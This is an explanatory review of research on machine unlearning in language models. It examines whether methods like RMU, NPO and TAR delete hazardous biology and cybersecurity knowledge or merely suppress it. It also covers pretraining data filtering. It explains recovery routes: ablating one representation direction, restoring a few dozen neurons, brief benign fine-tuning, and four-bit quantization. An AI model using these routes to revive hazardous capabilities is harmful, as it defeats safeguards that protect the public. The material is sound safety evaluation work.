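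RMU changes the model's weights, but it appears to work in much the same way. In *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai describe it as flooding the model's representations with "junk". They estimated the direction of the junk by running the original Zephyr-7B and the RMU version on hazardous prompts and subtracting one model's average representation from the other's. They then stopped the RMU model from writing along that direction, much as concept erasure projects out a direction, and some of the lost knowledge returned.

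Removing one direction doesn't teach a model any biology, so the answers must have come from weights that still worked after RMU. That direction also explains why linear probes found so little, since it dominates the representations that both the probes and the later layers take as input.

Refusal could also cause a low score. The LessWrong post *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* examined several unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. Its experiment on refusal worked properly on only one of them, made with a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, and recovered no knowledge from that version. The plain RMU version refused less often than the original model. Refusal therefore seems unlikely to explain RMU's low scores, though one usable case is weak evidence about other methods.

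### Earlier traces of the missing facts

Researchers had found signs of hidden knowledge before WMDP existed. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited single facts out of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, then applied the logit lens to its middle layers and collected the leading candidates. Attacks of this kind recovered a supposedly deleted fact 38% of the time. An attack counted as successful if the answer was anywhere in a limited list of candidates, so the figure is a better measure of whether a trace remained than of whether the model would state the fact.

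In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) identified individual vectors in a model's weights that promote words associated with one concept, such as the names in Harry Potter, and checked them before and after unlearning. The usual unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. Damaging the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the model harder to trick into revealing it.

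*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching to find where recall failed. The researchers gave the same question to the original and the unlearned model, copied internal values from the original into the unlearned one at a chosen point, and checked whether the answer returned. They traced most of the apparent forgetting to changes in how strongly the last layers drew on stored information, and found that the information itself had changed little.

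This evidence mostly concerned single facts or well-known concepts. It was still unclear whether it also applied to a broad hazardous subject or to the newer methods published for WMDP.

### Twenty-three unlearned models

The most detailed study of that question is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog on 23 November. Shone did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

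The researchers studied individual neurons. A neuron computes a number, called its activation, from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the model's representation. Only the activation varies with the text, so a researcher can examine both which text activates a neuron and what the neuron then adds. One tested model has about 460,000 neurons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study.

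Shone and Dunlap scored 23 public models, to which other people had applied unlearning, on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions of WMDP using two methods. The usual method takes the letter from A to D that the model prefers, and on this measure accuracy had fallen towards chance. The other method leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer.

Scoring a model by letter and by text can give different results. In an invented example, a question asks which disease Jenner took his material from, and the options are cowpox, chickenpox, measles and mumps. An unlearned model might give the four letters probabilities of 24%, 26%, 25% and 25%, and so choose chickenpox. When the same model continues the question in words, it might give "cowpox" a probability of 0.2% and each of the others less than 0.05%. It fails the question by letter but passes by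 text because "cowpox" is the most probable of the four options, although it would hardly ever write "cowpox" unprompted.

As mentioned earlier, 14 of the 23 models still put the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. That result came from ranking the answers by text, and Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) also reports it. Even a model that kept all its knowledge would be expected to miss some of those questions, because some of the original model's correct answers were lucky guesses. Doshi and Stickland measured a score of 46.6% for Llama-3-8B on the test. If a model with that score either knows an answer or guesses evenly among four, it knows about 29% of the answers, and guesses account for 38% of its correct ones. If it kept its knowledge but guessed again on the rest, it would rank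 the right answer first on about 71% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 25% if it had lost all its knowledge. Real models don't guess so evenly, so this scale is rough, but a share above one half is closer to the figure for full knowledge than to the figure for none.

### Disruption by topic and suppression near the output

Shone and Dunlap found two ways in which unlearning lowered the scores. The table combines the details that Infobae and 凤凰网 give.

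| | Disruption triggered by the topic | Suppression near the output |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Those with the best results on the standard test | Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and TAR |
| Neurons involved | Respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before, but stay weak on other text | Were already active on all text, and become 3 to 50 times stronger (hundreds of times in TAR) |
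| What happens to the answer | Noise upsets the computation | The model seems to compute it in the middle layers and lose it near the end |
| Effect on other text | Small | Damage there as well |

TAR trains a model against a simulated attacker who tries to reteach it the knowledge. The table shows that a method designed to resist recovery can still lower scores by suppressing the knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap compare the disruption to a backdoor, a hidden response that stays inactive until the input contains a trigger. Here the trigger is the topic of cybersecurity. Training produces this response, and nothing suggests that the model is pretending not to know.

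The benchmark's design helps explain why the best-scoring methods work like this. Developers train on the forget corpus, but the test covers facts that the corpus may not contain. A method that deleted exactly the facts in the corpus would leave the model's other cybersecurity knowledge intact and score poorly. Teaching the model to break down whenever the subject comes up scores better because it affects every question, including those on facts outside the corpus. Infobae reports that the researchers similarly thought a technique that really erased the information might not do well on current tests. RMU's ability to generalise from a sample of text, which had looked like an advantage, may therefore be a sign that it responds to the topic without removing the facts.

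The researchers tested these explanations by undoing parts of the change. In some of the models, they returned a few dozen neurons, roughly one in ten thousand, to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on which neurons they restored.

This control doesn't rule out every other explanation, because restoring a neuron puts back its original weights, which could contain some of the deleted knowledge. But 凤凰网 reports that in the companion study on how models store facts, deleting a single fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 test facts, so a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold the answers to many unrelated questions. More likely, they had been interfering with knowledge stored elsewhere.

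Another experiment avoids the problem because it restores no weights. In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the internal representations in one common direction. When the researchers removed only that direction, the models ranked the right answer first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. Removing one direction can't add hundreds of answers, so the models must still have had them.

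If the starting figures cover the same questions as the main test, these models scored below one half and are among the nine that failed it, even though they still had most of the answers. The count of 14 would then underestimate how many models kept their knowledge, and failing the ranking test would not be evidence of deletion.

### Deleting a fact without damaging its neighbours

The companion study also includes a case where researchers did remove a fact. After they intervened on the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges instead of García Márquez. Borges was also a famous Latin American writer, so the answer was apparently the model's best guess from the remaining clues.

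Some neurons help a model recall unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responded to questions about both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the author of the fourth gospel. In both cases it made the model more likely to output "John". A developer who deleted that neuron to remove knowledge of the hacking tool might also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible. Shared neurons don't rule out selective deletion, because facts also depend on many other neurons, but they make it harder to remove a whole subject without damaging other knowledge. The researchers suggest separating dangerous knowledge during training instead, although Anthropic cautions that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

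Unlearning methods differ in how much knowledge they leave in the model. The 2024 paper *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* reports that changing only the parts of the network known to help recall facts made unlearning more robust to new question formats and further training, and caused fewer side effects. This fits with what Hong, Yu and colleagues found, that damaging the stored vectors works better than the usual training.

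### What hidden knowledge is worth to an attacker

A model that ranks the right answer first out of four may not be able to use that knowledge. The test supplies the answer, and the model only has to prefer it to three others. An attacker would need the model to produce the answer without being shown it, then combine it with other answers in a workable plan. Infobae notes that the study did not measure whether any of the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The models tested were public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones.

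The ranking may also overstate a model's knowledge. Wrong answers sometimes sound unnatural after the question, so a model could rank them low without any knowledge of the subject. Running the same ranking on a never-trained reference would show how often this happens. Unnatural wording is less of a problem for the experiments that restored neurons or removed a direction, because they changed only the model and kept the same answers.

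Hiding knowledge can still be useful when users don't have access to the weights. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose users can send prompts and perhaps pay for some fine-tuning, but can't inspect the network or restore a chosen group of neurons. If such a model reliably fails on dangerous questions, many attackers will get no useful answer, even when the weights still contain one. Li and colleagues also suggested keeping the original model for approved users such as security professionals, because defenders can use the same knowledge.

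Anyone who downloads an open model can undo the change. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) claims that all existing unlearning can easily be reversed, through prompts as well as further training. That claim seems too strong for prompts, because the best rewordings in Doshi and Stickland's tests left every cybersecurity score below chance, and Peleg and colleagues trained models that resisted every rewording they tried. But hiding knowledge is still a poor basis for declaring a model safe to release openly, since a developer can't control what people do to the weights after release.

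### Reasoning when the topic itself sets off the failure

Most of this evidence is only about recall, and the ranking test measures an especially weak form of recall, in which the model only has to recognise an answer that the tester has written out. The mechanisms still suggest what would happen if someone explained a forbidden concept in the prompt.

Disruption triggered by a topic could stop a model from reasoning about it even when the prompt explains everything the model needs to know. If the forbidden topic were vaccination, a paragraph about weakened germs and immunity would trigger the disruption just as a quiz question would. Ren and colleagues saw something similar when a question about an author the model had been trained to forget disrupted its answer to an ordinary question next to it. In this respect, topic-triggered unlearning may restrict reasoning more than deleting the knowledge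 would, because a model that had only lost the facts could still follow the explanation.

That protection would last only while the model recognised the subject. A user could describe the same problem as a puzzle about locks and keys, or about a rumour that spreads through a town until enough people have already heard it. Replacing technical terms with common words isn't always enough. Doshi and Stickland's RMU model answered more of the cybersecurity questions when they were reworded this way, but was no more accurate on those it answered. Either the simpler questions still set off the disruption, or the rewording had removed details needed to answer them.

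Suppression near the output might leave more of the reasoning intact, since the model seems to reach the answer before losing it. But a problem with several steps would be harder if the model had to write down a suppressed word to use it in the next step. The cybersecurity part of WMDP includes questions about what a given piece of code does. Scoring these separately from the questions about tools and commands would be an easy way to find out whether unlearned models lose the facts, the reasoning or both.

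## Whether further training brings unlearned facts back

Fine-tuning a model on a little more text often reverses unlearning. This requires only the model's weights or access to a company's fine-tuning service, and no knowledge of which neurons the unlearning changed. The result can be hard to interpret, though, because the new text may teach the model the answers.

### Splitting the facts in two

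Deeb and Roger ruled out this explanation by choosing facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year the arcade game Pac-Man came out (1980). They made a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on most of them, and tested it on the rest. If retraining on the year Juan Carlos became king brings back Pac-Man's release year, the weights must still have contained the release year, because the model could not have worked it out from the other date. The method works because unlearning treated both facts in the same way, so reversing its effect on one tends to reverse it on the other.

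In most of their experiments, Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They used plain statements for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, since a model that has really lost a fact should fail in any format. They tried three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU, and training on false statements made from the wrong answers to each question. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

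| Set of facts | Contents | Where the model learned them | Recovery after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Original training | At least 88% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten groups of subjects, with four groups for retraining and another for the test | Original training | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Original training | At least 88% |
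| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two methods |

WMDP itself was unsuitable because some of its questions rely on the same information. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates aggressively, leaving 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They also removed questions that test a skill, such as predicting the output of a piece of code. Their result therefore concerns recall and does not show whether a model can reason with a concept.

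The 88% is the ratio described earlier, not an accuracy. If the original model scored 70% after the same retraining, an 88% recovery rate would mean the unlearned model scored 61.6%, or 81% of the original's accuracy above chance. Giving the original model the same retraining is an important control, because any general improvement at answering the questions should raise both scores.

Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but the model still did well on the unlearned dates after retraining. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why so much of the unlearned knowledge survived.

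They also checked that the test detects hidden knowledge when a model certainly has some. They fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on those the model was meant to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

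A model could still pass the test without having lost any knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering one might not recover the others. So although high recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, low recovery is weaker evidence that it is gone.

### Why facts added by fine-tuning behave differently

GradDiff and training on wrong answers resisted retraining well on the random birthdays. If the original model scored 98% here too, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of about 34%. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. That is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they took the best result from many training settings. The unlearned models may therefore have recovered almost none of the birthdays.

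Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training can easily reverse. A model's original training may include thousands of documents about the founding of the World Health Organization, alongside much else about the organisation. An invented birthday appears only in a short final stage of training, which unlearning may undo. This is a conjecture drawn from one set of invented facts, and it doesn't fit the RMU results well, since retraining recovered the birthdays there too.

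A small flaw in the data also affected the result. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information after all three methods. When Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, the recovery after GradDiff and training on wrong answers mostly disappeared.

The birthday results are the basis for Deeb and Roger's warning, mentioned earlier, about testing unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning, as TOFU does. A model would normally learn about weapons in its original training rather than in fine-tuning.

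### Recovery from harmless text

Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training text has little to do with the forgotten subject. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B on ten samples from WMDP's retain set, which covers general biology and leaves out the hazardous material. They compared two unlearned versions with one trained by DPO, a common method of safety training, to refuse hazardous questions. The table's last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that came back.

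| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology score before fine-tuning | After ten harmless samples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Trained to refuse | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The original model scored 64.4%. With 1,000 samples, all three versions recovered fully. RMU was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training, and NPO was somewhat harder. The 62.4% that Feng and colleagues cite from this work came from training on five samples of the forget set, not the retain set, so the ten harmless samples are cleaner evidence.

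Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested written answers as well. In one experiment, they made Llama-2-7b unlearn Harry Potter with Eldan and Russinovich's method, then fine-tuned it on passages from the books that never mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for house-elves' rights, the model answered "Emily" before fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" afterward. This kind of recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

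Hu and colleagues also removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 score the models' written answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Versions unlearned with gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO scored between 1.00 and 1.67 at first, and between 5.08 and 5.20 after fine-tuning on general background material that did not contain the answers. The unlearning trained only a small set of added weights, and Hu and colleagues found this kind especially easy to reverse. The scores may also exaggerate the recovery of facts, because an unlearned model that writes gibberish would score better just by writing clearly again.

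An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how harmless text can bring unlearned facts back. They fine-tuned a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the model produced "Anthony Mark" after this retraining.

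| Retraining steps | Pair appeared once in the original lists | Appeared 3 times | Appeared 5 times | Appeared 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the association between them intact. Once retraining made "Anthony" likely again, "Mark" became likely too, if the original association had been strong. For the same reason, facts that appear many times in the training data might be harder to remove than facts that appear once.

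### Topic or sentence structure

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that text on a related topic loses most of its advantage in reviving forgotten knowledge when every text is allowed the same number of training updates and the best result is recorded. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had found a larger advantage, but it trained for a fixed number of passes through each text, so larger collections produced more updates to the model. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did. However, the paper measured recovery by how many words the model's answers shared with the original model's answers, so some of the apparent recovery may have been a return to normal prose.

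In their main experiment, they made Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and asked questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" They used a stricter measure, counting an answer only if it contained the exact name. They then retrained the model either on other questions about the same authors or on identically worded questions about different authors. The identically worded questions restored far more names, even though none of those names appeared in them.

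The comparison may slightly understate how much topic matters. The questions about the same authors usually gave the name and asked for a detail such as the birthplace, while the test gave the birthplace and asked for the name. A model that learns a fact in one direction may not be able to use it in the other, so related text that put the detail before the name might have worked better.

The researchers traced the effect to how the answers to the name questions began. They all opened with much the same words, such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning reduced the probability of this opening more than that of the names. Questions about other authors restored the opening, and the model could then give the forgotten name.

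Sentence structure can't explain every case of recovery. Deeb and Roger unlearned plain statements and retrained with multiple-choice questions, so their retraining did not restore the suppressed sentences. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with names, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the lost pair every time, but Japanese text with the same ending restored it only 9% of the time, the same rate as gibberish. Lists of women's names restored it 20% of the time. Both the content and the form of the retraining text evidently mattered.

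### Recovery by compression

Unlearned knowledge can also return without further training. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization can undo unlearning.

The simplest form of compression rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step Δ:

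Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with four bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 34. Four-bit rounding turns both values into 25, which erases the change. With eight bits, the step is about 1.56, and the values round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives.

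Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because larger changes would damage the rest of the model. One common benchmark uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001 for unlearning, compared with 0.0003 in Llama 3 8B's original training. After four-bit compression, the unlearned model can therefore have nearly the same weights as the compressed original.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. After unlearning with methods that protected other knowledge, models retained an average of 21% of the forbidden knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit compression. Eight-bit compression changed little. In the table, "knowledge" measures how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, and "copying" measures how closely its continuation of a passage matched the original wording. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

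| Model | News, knowledge | Books, knowledge | Books, copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 → 54.4 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 99.8 → 85.3 |
| Never-trained reference | 33.1 → 36.0 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 14.3 → 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 28.9 → 50.1 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 0.0 → 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on the retain set | 27.1 → 50.9 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 13.0 → 75.6 |
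| NPO with retain-set training | 46.1 → 51.4 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 0.4 → 66.0 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on the retain set | 36.6 → 53.7 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 12.4 → 70.9 |

Compression barely changed the copying score of the reference model, which had never trained on the text, so the unlearned model's rise from 12.4 to 70.9 must come from text it still stored. The knowledge scores for the books are less striking, because the reference model scored 24.1 without training on them. The model unlearned with gradient ascent alone scored zero before and after compression, but only because the method had wrecked it.

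The models in these experiments learned the forget set through fine-tuning, so even knowledge learned that way can survive unlearning. The birthdays Deeb and Roger used may have been unusually easy to remove, or their stronger settings may have helped remove them.

Not every unlearned model recovers when compressed. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit compression raised one of SimNPO's scores from zero to 71 but lowered all four of RMU's. This may be because RMU concentrates its changes in a few layers, where they may be large enough to survive rounding. One recovery test isn't enough, though, because training on ten harmless samples reversed RMU's unlearning almost completely.

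Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent recovery by making larger changes, but only to the parts of the network most involved in the forbidden text. For gradient ascent with retain-set training, this lowered the compressed model's score for knowledge of the books from 33.7 to 4.8. It also lowered the uncompressed model's score on a test of general factual knowledge from 6.7 to zero. For the version of NPO that keeps the model close to the original, it greatly reduced copying after compression but slightly raised the knowledge score, from 34.2 to 36.9.

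### How much of the recovery is genuine

A model can regain a high multiple-choice score without regaining the ability to explain its answers. The 2026 forum study that tested refusal in unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B also fine-tuned six of them on school mathematics problems. The six models' biology scores rose by between 5 and 41 points, although the problems contained no biology. The score of the model unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%.

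Testers should also measure other subjects, as the study's MMLU scores show. Fine-tuning raised the GradDiff version's biology score from 26.4% to 54.1%, but it also raised its MMLU score from 24.9% to 54.7%. GradDiff had apparently damaged the model's ability to answer questions on any subject, and fine-tuning repaired it. The RMU version's MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement can't explain its recovery in biology.

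The study then examined the explanations two of the models gave for their newly correct answers. Removing a direction from the models' representations, rather than fine-tuning, had restored these answers. Only 40% of the RMU model's explanations supported the chosen answer, as did 47% of the RMU variant's. The rest contradicted the answer, gave no support for it or made no sense. A smaller check after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern.

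Much of the incoherence came from damage that the unlearning had already done. Even on questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the explanations supported the answer, so the incoherence doesn't mean that more than half the recovery was false. Some newly correct answers would also have been lucky guesses. RMU scored 53.9% after the direction was removed. If the model either knew an answer or guessed evenly among four, about 29% of its correct answers would be guesses. The samples were also small. The percentages are consistent with about 30 explanations per group, which would give a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way.

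Hu and colleagues found a similar gap for RMU, where fine-tuning easily restored multiple-choice answers but they could not get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten knowledge. An attacker might therefore get much less from a recovered RMU model than its score of over 60% suggests. There is stronger evidence that knowledge returns after unlearning with NPO or methods based on gradient ascent, because the retrained models reproduced exact names and long stretches of text that were not in the retraining data.

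### Training a model to resist retraining

Some developers try to make fine-tuning less effective. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. Deeb and Roger obtained a RepNoise model from its developers and retrained it with many different learning rates and training lengths. With the best settings, the retrained model did as well on the held-out facts as the original model did after fine-tuning. A tester who tried only a few settings might have concluded that the defence worked.

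TAR, which trains a model to resist simulated attempts to reteach it, has a similar weakness. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's developers showed it to be vulnerable to fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights. Łucki and colleagues say TAR stops some fine-tuning attacks but not others.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) proposes a simpler defence, paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning so that its questions no longer share the same structure. With paraphrased questions and 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on name questions about other authors recovered none of the forgotten names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, scoring an average of 0.31 on the retain set, against 0.16 with ordinary unlearning. The method therefore passes a test much like Deeb and Roger's, in which the retraining text can't supply the answers. But the model had learned the facts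 through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger also found that facts learned this way were easier to unlearn. Repeating the experiment with facts from the original training would give much better evidence that the defence works on hazardous knowledge.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

All these methods start with weights that once stored the forbidden knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether perfect behaviour would be enough if those weights remained. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a never-trained reference on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference's predictions on both languages, using the loss

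KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)),

where p and q are the probabilities that the reference and the bilingual model give to each possible next token x. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it fell close to zero in training. The models now behaved almost identically, but when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. It had kept something useful for Korean that its predictions no longer revealed. The same thing happened with models that learned addition and subtraction but were supposed to forget multiplication and division.

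Distillation trains a new network, called the student, to reproduce another network's predictions. The student copies what those predictions express but has no access to knowledge hidden in the other network's weights. When a student with random initial weights learned to match the same reference, it relearned the forbidden skill about as slowly as the reference did.

A developer who wants to remove knowledge usually has no reference model that was never trained on it, so Lee and colleagues also distilled students from models they had unlearned with GradDiff, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on forbidden text as uncertain as possible. The students resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they copied, and some came close to the reference model. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the unlearned model had kept only 62% accuracy on addition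 and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method. A student can inherit both the damage and any knowledge that still affects the predictions, so distillation still depends on good unlearning.

Distillation needs much more computing than ordinary unlearning because the student starts from nothing. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called UNDO, which partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

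θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, β is the size of the noise and α is the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 with a noise value of 1 becomes 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.86. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the model then takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering would require checking all of it. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

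They fine-tuned the models on the forbidden material itself, so their main result is about how quickly a model relearns a skill, not whether training on half of a set of facts brings back the other half. The student and the never-trained reference receive the same fine-tuning, so comparing them accounts for what the fine-tuning teaches. The arithmetic experiment also tests more than recall, because solving new multiplication problems takes a procedure as well as memorised facts. But a model that has learned only addition might work out multiplication as repeated addition. If the never-trained reference can do that, so can a student that matches it perfectly.

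## Leaving whole documents out of training

Unlearning and distillation both start from a model that has already learned the restricted material. A model trained only on filtered documents has no hidden knowledge from the removed documents for later training or compression to bring back, though it can still learn some of the same material from documents the filter missed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) measured how well filtering works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology.

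### From a word list to a classifier

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion from web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half higher-quality text, mainly scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of following instructions. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. They used the 24,453 scientific papers in the benchmark's forget set as examples of text to remove.

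The filter began with a word list. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, extracted technical terms from the papers and classified each as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their biology collection, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, including about 92% of the web pages, went straight into the training data.

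A small classifier could then check the documents the word list had caught, estimating the probability that each chunk of text was hazardous. If any chunk scored above 0.0105, the filter removed the whole document. The "strong" filter skipped this check and removed every document the word list had caught. The "weak" filter used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens.

Both filters removed 8.4% of the web pages in the first stage, or about 34.5 million documents. In the last stage, the strong filter removed 9.4% of documents and the weak one 5.0%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that all models had the same number of training tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even in a version that used the classifier throughout.

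### Documents removed by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. On a labelled test set, the word list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Among the web pages it flagged, the share of false alarms was probably even larger. When the researchers used the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pages. The classifier therefore rated about eight in nine of the pages removed by the word list as more likely harmless than hazardous.

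Even the weak filter, with its second check, made some crude mistakes, removing an article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code. It also removed medical text with obvious legitimate uses, including research summaries on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B and an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics.

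The word list included "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so the strong filter would discard an immunology lesson that mentioned both. A developer who used it to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of a model would also remove some ordinary teaching about vaccination. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead removes only the offending tokens, which could preserve the rest of such a lesson.

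### What the filtered models no longer knew

WMDP's biology questions are easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, leaving 868. They also ran a version with the options hidden, comparing answer texts as Shone and Dunlap did. Random guessing scores 25% in both versions.

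| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

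In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* study, the weakly filtered model kept half of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, and the strongly filtered model kept 58%. Luck can't explain these scores, because the margin of error for 868 questions is about three percentage points. A blog post about the study describes the filtered models' biology scores as near chance, but that is true only when the answer options are hidden.

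Guessing from the options probably explains part of the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the models' representations that would produce correct answers on 32 sample questions. These changes raised the models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores with the options hidden, and the researchers suspect that the models had become better at guessing. The models may also have learned some of the tested biology from the permitted documents.

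Another possible explanation for the lower scores is that the filter removed practice with exam questions rather than biology. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

Scores on the general benchmarks barely changed. The weakly filtered model's gain on LAMBADA is probably mostly noise, since the unfiltered model scored 51.9% in another of the paper's comparisons. But these benchmarks are a poor test of whether filtering removed medical knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues scored harmless biology separately, they left out virology and medical genetics, the subjects a filter like this is most likely to damage, because both overlap with WMDP.

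Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much filtering out medical documents harms a model's performance in biology, a neighbouring subject. They removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus, counted in tokens, and trained models of up to about one billion parameters on the rest. In the largest model, the loss on correct answers to medical questions rose by 1.27 compared with an unfiltered model. It rose by 0.44 on biology questions, about a third as much, and by only 0.03 on general subjects. Filtering was therefore fairly selective, but it also weakened the model in biology.

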